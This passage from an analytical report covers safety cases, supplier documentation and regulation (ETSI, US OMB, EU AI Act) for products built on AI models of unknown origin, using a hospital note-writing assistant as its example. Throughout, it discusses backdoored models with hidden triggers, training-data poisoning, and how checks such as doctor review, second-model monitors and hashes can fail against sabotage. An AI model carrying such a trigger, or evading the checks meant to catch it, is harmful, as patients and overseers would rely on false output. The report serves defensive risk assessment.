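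Someone also has to challenge the safety case. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, recommend challengers from outside the company whose goal is to find flaws, because developers inevitably have blind spots about their own systems. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, see merit in a more adversarial version, in which the challengers write a "risk case" against the system and the regulator reads both documents. Feakins and colleagues are sceptical, because the UK Ministry of Defence reviewed risk cases and rejected them, and because the idea's originators wanted risk cases to replace safety cases, not to accompany them. (Ibrahim Habli of the University of York co-wrote both this paper and McDermid's, so the disagreement is not between rival groups.) The ministry's decision concerned a different technology,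 and McDermid and colleagues favour risk cases because advanced AI is so uncertain. A model of unknown origin gives a further reason to use challengers, because the firm has already decided to use it and has little incentive to look hard for reasons to doubt it.

Lee and colleagues propose infrastructure for these roles. Developers would use a "builder" to assemble and update the case. Government bodies or accredited third parties would use a "validator" to check that the case is complete and its evidence authentic. A "registry" would store the approved versions, and could be particularly useful for shared inputs. If forty hospitals bought products based on the same downloaded model and one hospital found a defeater, the others could learn of it.

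The firm still has to decide what to write about the model, and has roughly four options: rely on an argument from the model's supplier, test the model independently, argue from the model's past use, or assume that the model may fail and show that the rest of the system limits the harm.

### Relying on the supplier's argument

Engineers usually divide the safety argument for a complicated product into modules, and a manufacturer can use a module written by a supplier. Habli and colleagues apply this idea to AI with four linked arguments. One is an ethics argument that weighs safety against values such as privacy and fairness. Another covers the whole system in its setting, including the people who oversee it. A third covers models trained for a specific purpose, and a fourth covers general-purpose models. In the hospital's case, the original developer would be the natural author of the general-purpose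 argument, and the small firm would write the purpose-specific argument about its fine-tuned version.

The firm would need more than the supplier's conclusion. Buhl and colleagues say that a safety case should specify the system, list the uses it does not cover (e.g. medical diagnosis), and state which later changes (e.g. fine-tuning) would require a new case. The firm therefore has to show that its use falls within those limits. Its use probably falls outside them, because the firm fine-tuned the model.

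A supplier also struggles to write a good argument without knowing how customers will use the part. The car industry's safety standard, ISO 26262, allows a supplier to analyse a "safety element out of context", and McDermid and colleagues describe one attempt, on which one of them advised. The part was a flat electric motor. A carmaker might install one at each wheel, or one on the rear axle and one at each front wheel, or use them only at the back. Analysing all the possible arrangements was more complicated than analysing an actual car. A general-purpose language model has far more possible uses than a motor.

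A supplier's safety argument may be sound but not address the risks that matter to the deployer. Habli and colleagues observe that work on frontier safety cases has focused almost exclusively on large-scale dangers, such as help with biological weapons. An excellent safety case showing that a model cannot assist a terrorist would not help the hospital determine whether the model invents allergies.

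McDermid and colleagues suggest that the model's developer pass on the general ways in which the model tends to go wrong, for example that it gets worse when its inputs differ from its training data. The team building the product would then ask what each of these could cause in its own setting. Safety engineers already have a routine for this, the hazard and operability study, in which they go through a system with prompts such as "omission" (something needed is missing), "commission" (something is there that should not be) and "other than" (the wrong thing is there). For a clinical note, these might suggest a missing allergy, an invented symptom and the wrong drug. The proposal is sensible, but McDermid and colleagues present it as a subject for research and have not tried it on a real product.

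Updates are another difficulty. Lee and colleagues note that many AI applications depend on models that a third party can change without notice, so the argument may no longer describe the version in use. A downloaded file stays the same until the firm replaces it, but if it comes from an anonymous account, there is usually no supplier's argument to rely on.

### Testing the part, or trusting its record

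If the supplier offers no argument, the firm can produce its own evidence. Independent tests of the assembled product can support a claim about ordinary errors, but not a claim that there is no hidden trigger. Testing also becomes impractical when the claimed error rate is very low. McDermid and colleagues say that engineers in traditional safety work might aim for one unsafe failure in a million operations, or fewer. To demonstrate that rate with 95% confidence, the firm would need about 3 million trials without a failure.

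Feakins and colleagues have a more basic objection to safety cases that rest on tests of a finished system. They criticize writers on frontier AI for presenting a model as safe to deploy because its developer has looked for problems and found none. They argue that in aerospace, a system is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and testing is only one of many steps.

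The criticism is a little unfair to Buhl and colleagues, who describe a safety case as a living document that the developer starts during design and keeps updating after release. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that Buhl and colleagues discuss this briefly. But the criticism does apply to a model from an anonymous account, which comes with no development records. If a safety case must cover the whole life of the part, the firm cannot write an adequate one for this model, however many tests it runs. It could still write one for the assistant, whose design it controls, but its first design decision was to use a model with no documented history. Feakins and colleagues say the first line of defence is to eliminate a hazard where possible, which here might mean choosing a better-documented model.

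An argument from past use tries to fill the gap with experience. Lee and colleagues include operational data among their seven families of evidence, alongside, for example, experiments, expert judgement and formal proofs. To rely on such data, the firm would have to show four things:

- The model in the earlier products was the same version.
- Those products used it for similar work.
- Someone counted how often people used it.
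- Someone would have noticed and reported the failures.

The last is usually the hardest to show, as in the case of Nabla's 7 million visits, whose recordings were erased. If the firm fine-tunes the model, it also can't rely on the earlier record, because its version has no history of its own. A long record is little evidence against deliberate sabotage, since whoever planted a trigger may be waiting for a more valuable target than the earlier users.

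A comparative claim needs less evidence from the record. Lee and colleagues observe that developers often argue that a new AI system is no worse than people or older software that nobody ever certified. They propose a reusable pattern for such arguments, intended for tasks with no agreed right answers to check against, and apply their approach to an AI system that evaluates tenders for a government. If the hospital makes this kind of comparison, it should remember that its doctors' notes may contain many errors but are unlikely to contain a backdoor.

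### Assuming the part will fail

The remaining option is to base the argument on safeguards, such as the doctor's check of each draft, rather than on the model. This is ordinary practice in safety engineering. McDermid and colleagues explain that engineers try to design a system so that no single failure can create a hazard, usually by adding backup parts or parts that work in a different way. Engineers check the design with a fault tree analysis, which works down from the hazard to the combinations of failures that could cause it, and a failure modes and effects analysis, which works up from each part's known failures to their effects.

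Suppose the hazard is that a patient receives ten times the intended dose of a drug because of a false entry in the notes. For this to happen, the model must write the wrong dose, the doctor must miss it when checking the draft, and the pharmacist must fill the prescription anyway. The firm doesn't need to know why the model wrote the wrong dose, because the later steps would be the same whether the cause was a misheard word, bad training data or a trigger.

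The sub-claim about the model now becomes a claim about the checks, which the firm can test by inserting false statements into drafts and seeing whether the doctors find them. If the doctors catch all of 300 inserted errors, then by the rule of three the firm can be 95% confident that they miss fewer than 1% of such errors. This has a large advantage over testing the model, because the firm can insert the harmful output directly without having to guess what would trigger it.

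The argument has its own weaknesses, though. The inserted errors must resemble what a compromised model would write, and a saboteur could choose errors that doctors tend to overlook, such as a missing sentence, which is probably harder to notice than a false one. Doctors who know they are in a trial may read more carefully than they will in routine work six months later, so the hospital would have to repeat the test. The firm must also have thought of every route to harm. If the assistant can send messages as well as write notes, checking only the notes leaves a route open. Finally, the protection may take more time than the assistant saves. If the doctor has to replay the whole recording for each draft, the hospital has little reason to buy the assistant.

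How practical this is depends heavily on context. McDermid and colleagues give the example of a humanoid robot, which may need a limit on the force it can apply to frail people in a care home. In a factory, the most important protection may be a way to switch off its autonomy before maintenance staff approach. Choosing either protection requires knowing where the robot will be used. The supplier of a general-purpose model does not know where its customers will use it, so the duty to make this kind of argument naturally falls on the integrator and the deployer.

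Some risk will remain, and someone has to accept it. Feakins and colleagues describe the British principle that a risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable". Under this principle, the person responsible, called the "risk owner", may stop reducing a risk when the cost of doing more would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement. The risk owner documents what was done and decides whether to accept the remaining risk. For the note-writing assistant, the risk owner would have to be someone at the hospital, since the firm cannot decide what risk the hospital's patients should bear.

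### What a weak claim does to the whole

A small calculation shows why an author might prefer to claim that harm would be limited. The figures are invented, and each is a degree of confidence that a claim is true. Barrett and colleagues compare this confidence to that of a weather forecaster whose forecasts of sunshine are wrong one time in twenty, and who can therefore be 95% confident in the next one.

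Suppose the hospital's safety officer has 0.95 confidence that the speech recogniser copes with the patients, 0.95 that staff will keep to follow-up visits, and only 0.60 that the model has no harmful hidden behaviour. The top claim needs all three to be true. If they are independent, the joint confidence is

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.60 ≈ 0.54.

So the officer's confidence in the whole case is little better than a coin toss, and more work on the recogniser would hardly help. Even certainty about the other two claims would only raise the result to 0.60. Now suppose the firm drops the claim about the model and argues instead that the checks will keep any false statement from causing serious harm, and the officer has 0.95 confidence in that. The result is

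0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.86.

The model is as trustworthy as before, but the safety case no longer depends on its trustworthiness. Barrett and colleagues describe the same trade-off in general terms, saying that a developer can make a very strong claim with less confidence or a more modest claim with more.

Even 0.86 may not be enough for a hospital, and a realistic case has many more than three claims. Barrett and colleagues tested two methods of combining confidence on a seven-component fragment of a safety case about cyber misuse. To reach 95% confidence in the fragment, they needed about 99.3% in every component. Seven components at 95% each would give only about 70%. They doubt anyone could reach such levels for claims that involve judgements about the future, and they expect the problem to be worse for a complete case.

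They also warn that their result assumes that the claims are independent and that all of them must be true. When every claim is necessary, the independence assumption has a limited effect. If three claims are each held at 0.95, the doubts about them add up to 0.15, so the joint confidence must lie between 0.85 and 0.95, however the claims are related. With the weak claim about the model, the range is 0.50 to 0.60, so the original case falls short under any assumption about dependence.

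The bigger danger is that the officer estimated the third 0.95 for the wrong conditions. Suppose she based it on how well doctors catch ordinary mistakes, and would have only 0.50 confidence in the checks if the model were sabotaged to produce plausible falsehoods. She still gives a 0.40 chance that the model has some hidden behaviour. Her confidence in the checks should then be 0.60 × 0.95 + 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.77, and the joint confidence drops from 0.86 to about 0.69. Most of the apparent gain from the new argument came from assuming that the checks, which are there to guard against a bad model, work as well against one as they do against ordinary mistakes.

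Dependence matters even more when a case relies on backups. The firm might add a second language model to check the first one's drafts. If each model independently misses one error in ten, only one in a hundred gets past both, but if they always miss the same errors, one in ten still gets through. Engineers call failures with a shared origin common-cause failures. McDermid and colleagues think these are a particular concern with AI, because two supposedly different models trained on the same data will probably have similar limitations. The firm does not know what data its downloaded model was trained on, so it has no good basis for claiming that the second model is different. A doctor or a simple dose-range rule would be a safer backup, since neither learned from that data.

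It is also unclear where reliable confidence figures would come from. Barrett and colleagues suggest having several language models act as an expert panel, which would make the estimates reproducible and perhaps more transparent. But a panel of similar models could give the same wrong answer each time, for the same reason that one model is a poor check on another. Their advice on defeaters seems more useful. They would rank doubts by how much each threatens the conclusion, how likely it is to prove justified, and how much effort it would take to resolve. A possible trigger seriously threatens the conclusion and cannot be resolved by any practical amount of testing, so the ranking would give the firm a reason to change the system around the model.

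### How much a good case proves

Buyers should not assume that a well-constructed safety case makes a product safe. Buhl and colleagues and Habli and colleagues favour safety cases but acknowledge that there is little robust evidence that they work. Habli and colleagues say that industries have adopted the method because it seems reasonable on its face. They also cite the review that followed the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft in Afghanistan in 2006, which drew attention to the risk that safety cases become a bureaucratic exercise. Feakins and colleagues call this "paper safety" and fear that it could result from writing safety cases after development to confirm a decision to release.

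A safety case probably still serves the hospital better than a folder of test reports, because the hospital can reject a stated claim about the model without having to show that the model is dangerous. But a firm that writes well could make a poor product look carefully considered, and a hospital without AI expertise might not notice.

### What frontier developers do, and who checks them

Frontier developers have begun to adopt safety cases, though it is not yet clear how rigorous theirs are. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI kept its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on hold while it worked to "establish more evidence of alignment before proceeding". OpenAI had itself made refusal the default until it had more evidence.

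On September 29 OpenAI published guidelines for this type of training. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that the guidelines describe safety cases as "an aspirational north star". In them, OpenAI concedes that it is hard to make safety cases as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. The guidelines do not cover the deployment of models, inside or outside the company. By November, OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had introduced safety cases and now required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, and from internal use to public release.

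OpenAI also explained there that it relies heavily on security restrictions during research because it cannot yet fully rely on a model's alignment to prevent harm. This is another example of the fourth option, and the safety case's author is the model's developer, with full access to the training data and parameters. A small firm can hardly rest its case on the good behaviour of a model it downloaded if OpenAI does not do so for a model it trained.

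The weak point in OpenAI's arrangement is who accepts the case. Its determinations "may be reviewed" with an internal advisory group and overseen by a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The author, reviewer and decision-maker can therefore all belong to the same organisation, which would also be hurt by any delay. Buhl and colleagues accept internal review as one use of safety cases, but they want different parts of the company to write and test the case, and they list third-party involvement as an unsolved problem.

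Outside checks are starting to appear. Lehane (2026), writing for OpenAI in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, called for mandatory national safety requirements based on what models can do, and for state legislation until Congress acts. Illinois SB 315 provides for annual independent audits from 2028. Some developers have also committed to embedded evaluators, outsiders who would work within the company. Audits and embedded evaluators could complement each other. An annual audit may come months after a decision to continue a training run, whereas an embedded evaluator could see the evidence while the decision is still open. But a developer can withdraw a voluntary commitment more easily than it can avoid a legal duty. Both checks require a known developer to examine.

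## Rules for buyers who choose a poorly documented model

A rule can bind whoever decides to use a model, even if the developer is anonymous and nobody can examine them. ETSI, a European standards body for telecommunications and computing, provides an unusually explicit example in *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EN 304 223, 2025). The standard allows poorly documented models, but a buyer who chooses one has to justify the choice in writing, add safeguards and inform the users.

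### Legal force and scope

The rules began as the *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*, which the UK government published in January 2025 and planned from the start to submit to ETSI. The code uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations, but it is voluntary, so a company that disregards a "shall" breaks no law. ETSI published its version as a technical specification in April 2025 and adopted it as a European Standard on 8 December 2025, with the provisions discussed here almost unchanged.

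The European Standard has more authority than the code, though it isn't a law either. National standards bodies had to publish or endorse it, and withdraw any conflicting standards, by 30 September 2026, but a company has to comply only if a law, a regulator or a customer demands it. The foreword does not link the standard to any EU law, and the text mentions the EU AI Act only to relate its own roles to those in the act. The hospital's practical option is probably to make compliance a condition of purchase in its contract with the small firm.

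The standard covers cyber security and deals mostly with attacks, so a note-writing assistant could comply with it and still transcribe allergies incorrectly. Most of the provisions apply to "Developers", who create or adapt a model, and "System Operators", who build it into an organisation's systems, whether their own or a customer's. The hospital is a System Operator. The small firm is both, because it fine-tuned the model and supplies it under contract.

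### What each side has to do

| Provision | Who | Duty | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.1.2-4 | Developers and operators | Assess the AI security risks of any external component and carry out due diligence | shall |
| 5.2.3-2 | Operators | Be able to justify, in documents, using a model or component that is "not well-documented or secured" | shall |
| 5.2.3-2.1 | Developers and operators | Assess the risks of that model or component and have mitigating controls | shall |
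| 5.2.3-2.2 | Operators | Share this documentation with end-users in an accessible way | shall |
| 5.2.3-3 | Developers and operators | Re-run evaluations on released models they intend to use | shall |
| 5.2.4-1 | Developers | Keep an audit trail of the system's design | shall |
| 5.2.4-1 | Developers | Make that documentation available to operators | should |
| 5.2.4-1.1 | Developers | Include training data sources, limitations and likely failures | should |
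| 5.2.4-1.2 | Developers | Release cryptographic hashes for model components they make available | shall |
| 5.2.4-2 | Developers | Record how they obtained public training data, where it came from and how they used it | shall |
| 5.2.4-2.1 | Developers | Include at least the source, such as the web address, and the time of collection | should |

The duty of due diligence covers every external component, however well documented, so the firm must assess the library that splits the audio into turns as well as the language model. The assessment has to fit the firm's "existing software development processes", which is convenient for a large company but gives little guidance to a firm with almost no such processes.

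Buyers must justify their choice only when a model is "not well-documented or secured", a phrase the standard does not define. The hospital's downloaded model clearly qualifies, but it is unclear whether a model from a famous company that publishes test results while keeping its training data secret would too.

The firm and the hospital must give the documentation to the doctors, because the doctors are the end-users. Patients do not use the assistant, so the provision gives them no right to learn that a model of unknown origin drafted their notes.

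The duty to re-run evaluations means that a buyer cannot simply rely on a published score, but ETSI relaxes it considerably in a May 2025 guide. In one of the guide's examples, an organisation building a chatbot on another company's model may either run independent tests or consult evaluations by others. Even re-running an evaluation mainly confirms the published score, and will not show how the model handles the hospital's consultations unless the evaluation includes similar ones.

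Developers must warn operators about security threats they cannot resolve and supply the information needed for user guidance, but sharing the record of the training data is only recommended. A developer could therefore meet every requirement while keeping that record to itself, and the operator would then have to justify using a poorly documented model.

### What a written justification can show

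The *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* recommends that a buyer's justification for choosing a poorly documented model cover the alternatives the buyer evaluated and "the absence of better suppliers". The UK government commissioned this guide to its code from John Sotiropoulos, a security architect, and ETSI later adapted his examples.

His most detailed example is a company that sells fraud detection. It finds a model on a public download site that raises fewer false alarms than any other, but the model has no documentation and its developer can't provide more details. Fewer false alarms would help the company stand out in its market, so it adopts the model and records how the model compared with others. It also scans the file for malicious code, tests the model against deliberately misleading inputs, and introduces it gradually on low-risk cases with extra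 monitoring. It contracts former members of the model's development team to help with the testing. It also explains the choice to customers in the gradual introduction and invites them to report suspicious behaviour.

The controls in this example are sensible, particularly the gradual introduction, but the justification is weaker. The false-alarm rate measures how often the model flags honest transactions, so comparing it doesn't test whether the model ignores certain dishonest ones, which is presumably what someone who planted a backdoor in a fraud detector would want. A saboteur who wanted companies to adopt the model would also have good reason to make it perform well. If the company can hire people who built the model, it could ask them how they trained it and partly fill in the missing documentation, but a firm that downloads a model from an anonymous account can't do this.

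The standard's own example of a justification is that "there was no other supplier for said component". Suppose the small firm says that only one downloadable model copes with the local dialect. This explains why the firm chose the model, but it is no evidence that the model is safe. An observation supports a claim only if it is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false, and the firm would have found only one suitable model whether or not that model contained a trigger. In Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change a probability, the prior odds of a trigger are multiplied by

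P(one supplier | trigger) / P(one supplier | no trigger) ≈ 1.

If the hospital put the chance of a trigger at 5% before hearing that there was no alternative, it should still put it at 5% afterwards.

The lack of other suppliers affects what the hospital would lose by refusing the model. The person who accepts the remaining risk may reasonably weigh that loss, so the lack of suppliers belongs in the file. But even without another supplier, the doctors could keep typing their own notes, and a justification that omits this option lacks a meaningful comparison.

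A sufficient justification for the assistant might contain the following:

- The exact file the firm downloaded, with its hash and the date and place of the download.
- What is missing from the documentation, and how the firm tried to obtain it.
- How better-documented models performed on the same consultations, and what it would cost to use no assistant.
- What a sabotaged model could do with the access it has, and how often the doctors caught false statements that testers inserted into drafts.
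- Who accepted the remaining risk, and what discovery would make them withdraw the product.

Only the material on sabotage and the doctors' checks is evidence about safety. The rest lets someone else review the decision, which is useful but will not protect a patient by itself.

The provision does not name anyone who must be convinced by the justification. Operators also choose their controls partly according to cost and their own tolerance for risk. They therefore have a burden of production but no clear burden of persuasion, and by default they use the model. An outside assessor could change this. Sotiropoulos deliberately left verifying compliance to standards bodies and certifiers, and ETSI now has a separate specification for it, TS 104 216. A hospital that wants a burden of persuasion could require in the contract that its own safety officer accept the justification before the product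 goes live.

### What hashes and data records prove

A cryptographic hash is a short string of characters calculated from a file. SHA-256, the example in ETSI's guide, turns a file of any size into 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The developer publishes the model file's hash, and the buyer calculates the hash of the downloaded file and compares the two. Changing a single parameter of the model changes the hash completely, and the chance that an accidentally damaged file would still match is about 1 in 10^77. Nobody knows a practical way to construct a different file with the same SHA-256 hash.

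A matching hash proves that the buyer has the same file the developer hashed, but that file may still be unsafe. If the developer planted a backdoor before calculating the hash, the compromised model will match. The buyer also has to trust the place where the hash appears, because an attacker who takes over a download page can replace both the model and its hash. ETSI's guide therefore suggests that developers of open models also publish hashes on their own website and code repository, though an anonymous account may have neither.

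Fine-tuning changes the parameters, so the original hash won't match the assistant's model. The firm counts as a developer and would have to give the hospital a new hash. If the firm instead sent its text to another company's model over the internet, neither the firm nor the hospital would have a file to check.

Hashes are more useful once somebody has found a problem. If one hospital discovers that a model is compromised, others can compare hashes to see whether they have the same file, even if their suppliers gave it a different name.

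Records of public training data work in much the same way. ETSI accepts that developers will probably discover data poisoning only after training, "if at all". Suppose a website reports that someone altered its doctor–patient conversations between 3 and 9 March. A firm that logged each web address and the time of collection can check whether it collected any of the altered text. The small firm in the hospital's case, whose engineer found the conversations online, may have no way to tell. But a log can't show that the data were clean, and it doesn't help with an attack nobody has reported.

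### Looser treatment of open-source models

ETSI notes that some of the developers' provisions are "less applicable" to systems involving open-source models, and refers readers to the guide for details. The standard itself does not list the provisions. (At one point it directs readers to clause 5.2.2 for the relevant provisions on open source, but that clause contains none.)

In the guide's example, a small organisation releasing an open model is exempt from formal supply-chain frameworks, but it still publishes hashes and a description of the model and asks data contributors for the web address and time of collection.

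Operators get no equivalent concession, and ETSI defines their role as covering both open-source and proprietary models. So when the developer of an open model documents less, the buyer has more to assess and justify. There are good reasons to spare volunteers who give models away, but the arrangement assumes that the buyer can make up for the missing documentation, and a buyer can't do that for a hidden trigger. The UK government says that companies that only sell models, without developing or deploying them, are probably outside its code, so a distributor could resell the anonymous model with no duty under the code to document it.

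### How much buyers can trace

All these duties assume that a buyer knows which models and components it is using. *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2026), by the British innovation company Plexal and the University of Oxford's Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre (GCSCC), suggests that many do not. Plexal and GCSCC surveyed 18 people from 13 organisations before a workshop in September 2025. Of the respondents, 78% reported limited or partial visibility of their organisation's AI supply chain, and 28% reported a change of vendor because of trust or compliance problems.

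The percentages correspond to 14 and 5 of only 18 respondents, some of whom worked for the same organisation. Even if they had been a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the 78% figure would run from about 52% to 94%. Their organisations included Microsoft, Cisco, BAE Systems and Lloyds Banking Group, which probably know more about their suppliers than a typical hospital does. If so, the survey understates the problem for ordinary buyers.

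Plexal and GCSCC attribute the poor visibility partly to how companies buy AI. A company may know little about a model's training data, whether it uses the model as an online service or downloads it. The researchers recommend a bill of materials for AI, an inventory of the models, datasets and software in a system. ETSI's guide warns that the established software bill of materials leaves out models and datasets, and that versions covering them are still emerging.

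The duty to justify choosing a poorly documented model is weaker when a hospital buys a finished product, because the hospital may not know that the product contains such a model and would then have no reason to ask for a justification.

### Testing without access in the US government

In April 2025 the US Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued memorandum M-25-21, which sets minimum practices for federal agencies' use of "high-impact" AI, including testing before deployment. A use is high-impact if the AI's output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on rights or safety. An agency without access to the source code, models or data must test by other methods, "such as querying the AI service and observing the outputs", or giving the vendor evaluation data and obtaining the results.

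The memorandum still appears to be in force. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) refers agencies to it for the meaning of "pilot", although the memorandum may have changed since then.

Both testing methods rely on black-box access, so neither is likely to reveal a hidden trigger. Sending data to the vendor has another weakness, because the vendor runs the test and could train its system on the questions. Elsewhere in the memorandum, OMB recommends checking for this and documenting where training data came from.

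The default for agencies is much stricter than ETSI's. Agencies had 365 days to document that their high-impact uses follow the minimum practices, and they must safely discontinue any that do not comply. Small, time-limited pilots are exempt if the agency's chief AI officer certifies them. A government hospital's note-writing assistant would count as high-impact if its notes were a principal basis for treatment, and a doctor's review of the drafts would not automatically exempt it.

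Before deploying a high-impact system, an agency must also complete an impact assessment that includes a summary of the data used to train it. If the model's origin is unknown, the agency can query it from outside but cannot summarise training data that nobody will describe. It would need the vendor's help or a waiver from the chief AI officer. One ground for a waiver is that compliance would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". Like the absence of another supplier, this is a reason for needing the system but isn't evidence that the system is safe. Still, the officer must base the waiver on a written risk assessment, report it to OMB within 30 days and certify every year that it remains valid. The agency must also generally publish a summary of the waiver and its justification, so people outside the agency can challenge the reasoning.

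## Parts built by others under the EU AI Act

ETSI and OMB leave the user of a poorly documented model to fill in what its developer left out. The EU's AI Act also puts the main duty on a company near the end of the supply chain, but it tries to make suppliers help. That company, which the act calls the provider, must show that an entire high-risk product complies, including the parts it did not build. Its suppliers must give it the information it needs to do so. This arrangement suits identifiable suppliers under contract better than anonymous accounts on download sites.

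### Who answers for the assistant

Suppose the hospital is in the EU. According to National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*, the high-risk category covers AI used as a safety component in regulated products, such as medical devices, and AI for certain sensitive uses, such as hiring, credit scoring and law enforcement. A note-writing assistant might fall into the first group if it counts as a medical device, so suppose that it does. The small firm is the provider because it sells the assistant under its own name.

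The firm must run a risk-management process, ensure that the assistant is accurate and secure, write technical documentation, and keep monitoring the product after sale. All of these duties also cover parts made by others. In *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), a paper for the Brussels think tank CERRE, Schnurr points out that the firm has to assess how each supplier's part affects the product's risks. The firm therefore has the burdens of both production and persuasion, and if it cannot meet them, it cannot legally sell the assistant in the EU.

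The duties for high-risk products do not apply yet. The European Commission, which enforces the rules on general-purpose models, and National Law Review give the following dates:

| Date | What starts |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of developers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's power to enforce those duties, including with fines |
| 2 August 2027 | The same duties for models that were on the EU market before August 2025 |
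| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for sensitive uses, such as hiring |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |

The last two dates come from the Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the Act on 27 July 2026 and postponed the original deadlines of August 2026 and August 2027. The firm therefore has until August 2028, but the developer of a general-purpose model released in 2026 must already comply.

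### Where the data came from

The firm's most obvious problem is the conversations its engineer found online. The current text of *Article 10*, published by the European Commission, requires a provider's data practices to cover how the data was collected, where it came from and, for personal data, the original purpose of the collection. Recordings of patients talking to their doctors are clearly personal data, and nobody at the firm knows who made them or why.

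The provider must also identify any data gaps that prevent compliance and work out how to address them. The firm's realistic solution is to replace the conversations of unknown origin with recordings whose history it knows, because writing down that the origin is unknown would only document the problem. The act is stricter here than ETSI's standard, which would accept a written justification with safeguards.

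The data quality requirements are less strict. Datasets must be relevant and sufficiently representative, and "to the best extent possible" free of errors and complete. The requirement for representative data should help the hospital, because an assistant trained on conversations from one region may learn little about the accents in another. But a dataset can look free of errors and still change a model in ways nobody intended, as the number lists from the owl-loving model did.

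It is less clear whether the firm must also account for the text that trained the downloaded model. The firm chose the conversations, but somebody else chose that text, and Article 10 is not explicit on the point. Schnurr would have suppliers that trained a model describe their training, validation and testing data separately, which would help the firm whether or not it has this duty. If developers use no training techniques, the article covers only their testing data. A firm that used a downloaded model unchanged seems to have a weak claim to this lighter treatment. It trained nothing itself, but its product would still depend on a trained model, and accepting the claim would reward the firm for knowing less.

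### What an importer has to check

If the firm were outside the EU, a distributor that brought the assistant in could be its importer. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 23 Obligations of Importers* sets out the checks an importer must make before placing a high-risk system on the market:

- The provider has carried out the conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that the product meets the act.
- The provider has drawn up the technical documentation.
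- The product has its CE mark, declaration of conformity and instructions.
- The provider has appointed an authorised representative.

An importer can do all this without running the software. It checks that the papers exist, but the list doesn't require it to test the assistant or repeat the firm's risk assessment. It may not sell a product that it has sufficient reason to believe does not comply, according to INNOQ's online edition of the act. It would probably have such a reason if it read in the documentation that the conversations came from "the internet". This gives importers an incentive not to read the documentation too closely. But the authorities can demand the documents that demonstrate conformity, according to the text of *Article 23*, so an importer that never looked at them is taking a risk.

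An importer's checks apply to finished high-risk systems, so no one performs them on a model that a firm in Paris downloads from an account on another continent.

### How the hospital could become the provider

A deployer, importer or distributor can take on all the provider's duties without having built anything. *Article 25*, in the European Commission's current text, lists three ways this can happen:

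- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market.
- It substantially modifies such a system, and the system remains high-risk.
- It changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk.

The hospital might do the first by presenting the assistant as its own product, although a contract can leave the duties with the firm. It could more easily change a system's purpose by accident. For example, a personnel manager might start using the hospital's general chatbot to rank job applicants, and hiring is one of the listed sensitive uses. Schnurr thinks that using a general-purpose system for a high-risk task would probably count as changing its purpose. The hospital would then have to show that the chatbot complies, despite knowing almost nothing about how it was built.

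The original provider has to help in these cases, and the Digital Omnibus spelled out how. Under the amended Article 25(2), it must supply enough technical documentation to assess compliance, describe known limitations and ways the system fails, and give targeted access for testing, where these are relevant. But it can avoid this duty by clearly specifying in advance that nobody is to turn its system into a high-risk one. The hospital would then have to prove compliance as the provider without any right to the original provider's evidence. This exemption is fair to a chatbot company that never wanted its product used for hiring, but it means the hospital should read the terms of use before its personnel manager uses the chatbot that way.

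### The agreement with suppliers

If the hospital leaves the assistant as it is, the small firm remains the provider and has to get information from its own suppliers. Article 25(4) requires a provider and any third party that supplies "an AI system, AI model, tools, services, components, or processes" to specify in a written agreement the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply. Suppliers that offer tools, services, processes or components to the public under a free and open-source licence are exempt, unless what they offer is a general-purpose model.

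For the assistant, this seems to work out as follows:

| Part | Must its supplier make an agreement with the firm? |
|---|---|
| Open-source library that splits the audio into turns | No |
| Open-weight general-purpose language model | Yes, even if the licence is open-source |
| Open-source speech recogniser | Probably not, if it can only transcribe |
| Paid cloud transcription service | Yes |
| Conversations found online | Unclear, because the article does not name datasets |
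| Drug-name lookup on a public website | Unclear, if the firm and the website have no contract |

The better reading of Article 25(4) is that its exemption for open-source components still covers narrow models such as the speech recogniser. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a model that can only transcribe speech as too narrow to be general-purpose, however much computing went into it. Since the July amendment, Article 25(4) has named "AI model" separately from "components", which could be read to mean that the exemption no longer covers any models. But then the exemption would not need to exclude general-purpose models.

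The rule for the language model is deliberate. Legislators evidently thought that so much depends on a general-purpose model that its developer should help a high-risk provider even after releasing the model for free. But the firm cannot sign an agreement with an anonymous account, and the article does not specify what happens without one. The firm's own duties stay the same, so it would have to find other evidence or another model.

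### What model developers owe everyone downstream

Developers of general-purpose models also have duties that do not depend on anybody building a high-risk product. Under Article 53, as the European Commission explains in its answers to common questions, they must give companies that build on their models a description of:

- the tasks the model is meant for, and the uses the developer accepts;
- its architecture, number of parameters, and forms of input and output;
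- the instructions, infrastructure and tools for integrating it;
- the type and provenance of the training, testing and validation data, and how the developer curated them.

The developer must offer this documentation without being asked and keep it up to date. It must also keep a fuller technical file, which the AI Office, the Commission's unit for AI, can request. It must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content.

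The small firm lacks the description of the data, but the developers of many open models do not have to provide it. According to the Commission's guidelines, the act exempts a developer from both the technical file and the downstream documentation if it releases the model under a free and open-source licence, publishes the weights, architecture and information on use, and does not make money from the model. A licence that allows only research, or requires extra permission above a certain number of users, does not qualify. The exemption also does not cover models "with systemic risk", the act's term for the most advanced ones.

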